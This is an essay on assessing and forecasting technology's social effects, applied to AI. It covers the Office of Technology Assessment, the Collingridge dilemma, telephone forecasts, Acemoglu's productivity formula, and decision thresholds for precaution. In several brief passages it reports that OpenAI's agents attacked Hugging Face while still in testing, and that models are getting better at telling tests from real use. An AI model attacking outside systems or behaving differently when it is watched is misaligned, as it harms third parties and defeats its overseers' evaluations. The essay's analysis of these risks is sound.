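Even a builder with excellent intuition about AI agents has had little practice at predicting what hospitals, courts or employers will do with them. An impact assessment studies a technology's likely effects on society by looking beyond the technology itself to markets, institutions and behaviour. Assessors ask who will buy it, who will bear the costs and which laws or habits will change in response. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) gives the example of Whirlpool's household trash compactor, which the company launched in the 1970s without properly considering its effects on waste disposal. The press turned against it, some places banned it, and Whirlpool withdrew it.

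Builders also have less reason to look for such effects. Scientific American's *The Assessment of Technology* argued in 1970 that companies and public agencies mostly estimate the gains and losses to themselves. They can do this competently and still miss the harm to everybody else, such as polluted air.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 the American Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to study the effects of new technologies for it. A National Academy of Sciences panel had already examined how such assessments should work. The National Academies' *Existing Processes of Assessment and Decision* recounts that the panel considered basing its report on historical cases but decided against it, partly because it would have needed a representative set of examples, which nobody had then or has now.

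The Office produced about 750 reports. Its staff consulted engineers, economists and interest groups, and usually set out options instead of recommending one. In 1988 it examined President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. It judged that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war, because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. The Office reached this judgement by asking how people would have to use the system. Carlsmith describes a similar problem with AI.

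Its record is hard to judge, because a list of options can't turn out wrong and nobody ever built the full missile shield. Congress closed the Office in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year. Critics had complained that its reports took too long, often well over a year, and an AI company may release several new models in that time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't foresee its harmful effects. Once the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Banning leaded petrol would have been cheap in the 1920s, but by the time scientists could measure the harm, refineries and most of the world's cars depended on lead.

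Collingridge advised people to rely less on prediction and to prefer reversible choices. This suits some uses of AI well. A school can stop using an AI tutor at the end of term, and a company can withdraw a model in an afternoon, unless thousands of firms have come to depend on it or somebody has stolen a copy. When a choice is hard to reverse, people need some foresight, so it matters how good past assessments have been.

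### What people expected of the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected early forecasts about the telephone and compared them with what happened. Elon University's *1870s*, a history of the telephone that draws on Pool's 1983 book, lists predictions that it would strengthen democracy, help criminals, let people move out of the cities and bring world peace.

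Some of the failures came from people who knew the technology well. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Alexander Graham Bell to the patent, wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had no commercial value at present, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026). In the 1890s, John Carty, later AT&T's chief engineer, foresaw wireless telephones. But he badly misjudged the telephone's social consequences, expecting a worldwide system to join all peoples in "one brotherhood".

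People who knew the market also misjudged the telephone. In 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. His telegraph company was carrying more than four times as many messages as ten years earlier, so he had little reason to expect a rival. William Preece, the British Post Office's chief engineer, said in 1878 that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. He had considered what customers would want, but assumed that cheap messengers would always be available.

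*Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) reports Pool's findings that the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together, and that few forecasters had done any market analysis. Bell was an exception. In 1878, when most customers rented telephones in pairs to connect two places, he wrote to investors in London describing wires that would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any subscriber to any other. He wanted their money, so he had to explain who would pay for the service as well as how it would work.

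This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine the two kinds of knowledge, but the evidence is weak. Bell and his colleagues helped his forecast come true by later building the network he had described. Pool also knew the outcome when he judged which forecasts were good, and warned that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

Larger counts give similar results. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked American predictions from those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Expertise helped very little, and knowing the particular field did not help at all. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel rated 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and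 Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967, and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communications did much better than the rest, probably because they extended steady trends.

If, as Wise's results suggest, the effects of inventions are harder to predict than the inventions themselves, a builder's good record of predicting capabilities is weak evidence that they can predict effects. But nobody has shown that outside assessors predict effects well.

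### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known economic assessment of AI is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. The central calculation is a single multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

If tasks that account for 5% of all costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 1% less.

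For the first number, Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy, and another that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of such tasks within ten years. Multiplying these gives 4.6%. For the second, he averaged two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time that professionals needed for writing tasks by 40%, and in the other an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% more productive. The average is 27%, but labour makes up only a little over half of costs, so the total saving is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.55%, because the experiments had used tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

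AI has since overtaken several of these inputs:

- The 20% came from judgements about what language models could do in 2023, when GPT-4 could handle software tasks of about 4 minutes. Agents can now finish tasks that take a person a working week.
- The 23% came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a system built for its own purpose. A general model needs much less of this.
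- The 27% came from tools that suggested text to a person. They could not carry out a job on their own.
- Acemoglu left out AI's effect on scientific research, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that it already matters in AI research.

Small changes to the inputs can together make a large difference to the result. If AI could help with 40% of tasks, firms found it profitable for half of those, and the total saving on those tasks was 30%, the gain would be 6%, about nine times Acemoglu's figure. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different published values into the same formula in 2024 and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68, or roughly 7% over a decade. The formula is reliable only for fairly small changes because it treats each task's share of the economy as fixed, so it can't describe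 an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

But Acemoglu's forecast has not failed. It runs to about 2034, and so far the measured gains from using AI have been small. A forecaster can be wrong about what AI can do and still be roughly right about its economic effects, if firms are slow enough to change.

### Newer forecasts and the International AI Safety Report

Most later estimates by economists are higher, though few are dramatic. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055. It assumed that AI would affect about 40% of the economy and that savings would grow as the tools improved.

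*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median economist expected growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate, and only about 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly. Experts disagreed more because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than because they had different views of how capable AI would become. Much of the disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone accepted the builders' forecasts of capability.

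Economic models mostly leave out catastrophes, which official risk reports do cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It covered misuse, malfunctions and wider effects such as those on jobs. It found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, and that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. It also found that AI models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use.

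Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, so builders and outsiders are hard to separate here. The panel's breadth makes the report harder to dismiss as one camp's opinion, but broad panels also tend to describe disagreements instead of making forecasts that anyone could score. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. Governments may lock in useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for strong evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months after the report was published.

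### Missing institutions and fixed capabilities

Scholars of technology assessment have a sharper complaint about the debate over extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found through two large academic databases in September 2024. Almost none discussed the institutions, infrastructure or economic conditions that a dangerous AI would depend on. Most treated AI as a separate agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues ask who would own such a system, where its chips would come from and what governments would be doing meanwhile. They also argue that because attention is limited, dramatic scenarios draw it away from present problems such as the power of large technology companies.

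The events of July 2026 support the first point. OpenAI's agents could do what they did partly because one team's warning in May had not reached the people who needed it. A paper that covers only the agent's abilities and goals would miss that cause, and so miss one of the easier remedies.

The review is less convincing as an assessment of the danger itself. Much of the serious argument about AI risk appears in books, blogs and company reports, which the review deliberately excluded. Bareis and colleagues criticise authors who assume that machines will become conscious, but the main arguments about agents pursuing the wrong goal don't depend on consciousness. The review also did not measure whether concern about extinction reduces concern about anything else.

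People worried about extinction can also reply that assessors make the opposite mistake, treating AI's abilities as fixed while studying everything around it. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), for example, calls fears of extinction "clearly exaggerated" and sensibly proposes audits, impact assessments and evidence about particular tasks at work. But it relies on productivity experiments from 2023 and similar studies to conclude that AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them. That may still be true, but experiments with tools from 2023 can't show it for the agents of late 2026, and relying on them is the same sort of mistake Preece made about messenger boys.

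### Splitting the question into three

If builders tend to neglect institutions and assessors tend to neglect progress, each group can answer the part of the question it knows best. Take the claim that within ten years AI will leave large numbers of office workers without comparable work. This requires three things:

1. Capability: AI becomes able to do most office work.
2. Deployment: given that ability, most large employers use AI to do the work.
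3. Consequence: given that use, many of the displaced workers fail to find comparable jobs.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. The figures below are invented.

| Whose estimates | Capability | Deployment | Consequence | Whole sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builders | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Outsiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Builders on capability, outsiders on deployment | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 11% |

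The combined estimate uses each group's judgement where it comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition. It uses the builders on capabilities, because they get clear feedback within months, and the economists on employers, because they have studied how firms took up earlier technologies. Averaging the builders' and outsiders' final answers would give 18%, but it would weight the builders' guess about employers as heavily as the economists'.

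The method also shows where people disagree. Here the two groups agree on the third step, whether displaced workers would find new jobs, so debating it further would not bring them closer, but a study of how quickly employers hand whole jobs to AI might.

### Where this fails

The most serious problem is that capability may speed up deployment. The outsiders' 0.3 is based on technologies that, unlike AI, could not help with their own adoption. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence would remove institutional obstacles "technological determinism". They may be right that such claims are often exaggerated, but the method assumes this.

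Suppose the builders' 0.7 combines a 0.3 chance of AI that can do office work but needs people to introduce it at work, and a 0.4 chance of AI that can largely do that itself. Outsiders might keep their estimate of 0.3 for the first kind and raise it to 0.8 for the second. The total is then (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) × 0.5, or about 21%, almost twice the earlier answer. Each group should therefore say what it assumes about the step before its own, because an economist who thinks strong AI unlikely may never have seriously considered how firms would respond to it.

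Some dangers can arise without deployment in the ordinary sense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. For a takeover by AI, the second step would have to be judging whether a system gets enough access and freedom to act. An economist's knowledge of how hospitals buy software is of little use for that judgement, and security specialists would know more.

Trusting builders on the first step is also safer over short periods. Clemson University's *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of notes on the historian David Nye, distinguishes three kinds of prediction: projections about new models less than three years ahead, forecasts of improvements up to ten years ahead, and long-term predictions of fundamentally new devices. A builder's view of next year's model is a projection, while a view of superintelligence is probably a long-term prediction. Fisher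 and Severini likewise point out that detailed knowledge of today's AI isn't enough to describe AGI with any certainty.

Nobody has a good record on the third step. If the 0.5 could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the combined answer would range from 2% to 19%. The multiplication also covers only one route to the harm. For example, workers could lose their jobs because a few new firms use AI well, even if most large employers never adopt it. A full estimate would have to add the other routes without counting any overlap twice.

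### When to act

A probability of 11% doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let p be the probability of a harm, L its cost, C the cost of a precaution and e the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p > C / (e × L).

Suppose a precaution would remove 40% of the risk, and the harm would cost 50 times as much as the precaution. The threshold for acting is then 1 / (0.4 × 50), or 5%. The builders' 32% and the combined 11% are both above it, and the outsiders' figure, 4.5% before rounding, is just below. If the harm would cost only 5 times as much as the precaution, the threshold rises to 50% and none of the three estimates justifies acting. Disagreement about the probability affects the decision only when the threshold lies between the two sides' estimates.

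The formula leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that in a year everyone will know whether the danger is real, but that by then the precaution will remove only 20% of the risk. If the precaution costs 1, acting now is worth 20p − 1 on average. Waiting, and taking the precaution only if the danger is real, is worth 9p. The chance to learn therefore raises the threshold for acting now from 5% to 1/11, or about 9%, which is still slightly below the combined estimate. If the precaution would work just as well in a year, waiting would be better at any of the three estimates. This trade-off between learning more and acting while it is still effective is the Collingridge dilemma. It favours starting early with precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as outside evaluators and better security, while people collect evidence about the expensive ones.

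However, this reasoning could justify stopping any new technology, because the threshold falls almost to zero if L is large enough, and somebody can always imagine a way for the technology to kill everyone. The problem is worst for people who count every possible future person, a view called longtermism, which Bareis and colleagues found in parts of the literature. If 10 million billion people could live in the future, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would mean losing 10 million lives on average, which would outweigh most present benefits. The same reasoning could also justify building AI as fast as possible, in case it prevents a pandemic that would otherwise have ended humanity, so it isn't much help in choosing between stopping and building.

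The objection is much weaker if people count the harm done by precaution in the same way as the harm it is meant to prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A pause that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, on average, 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive, which would justify up to about 13 years of delay. A reduction of 0.001 points would justify only about seven weeks. These figures are invented too, and they ignore future generations, which many people will think a serious omission. But this way of counting doesn't justify stopping every technology, or stopping AI for ever. Whether a precaution is justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.
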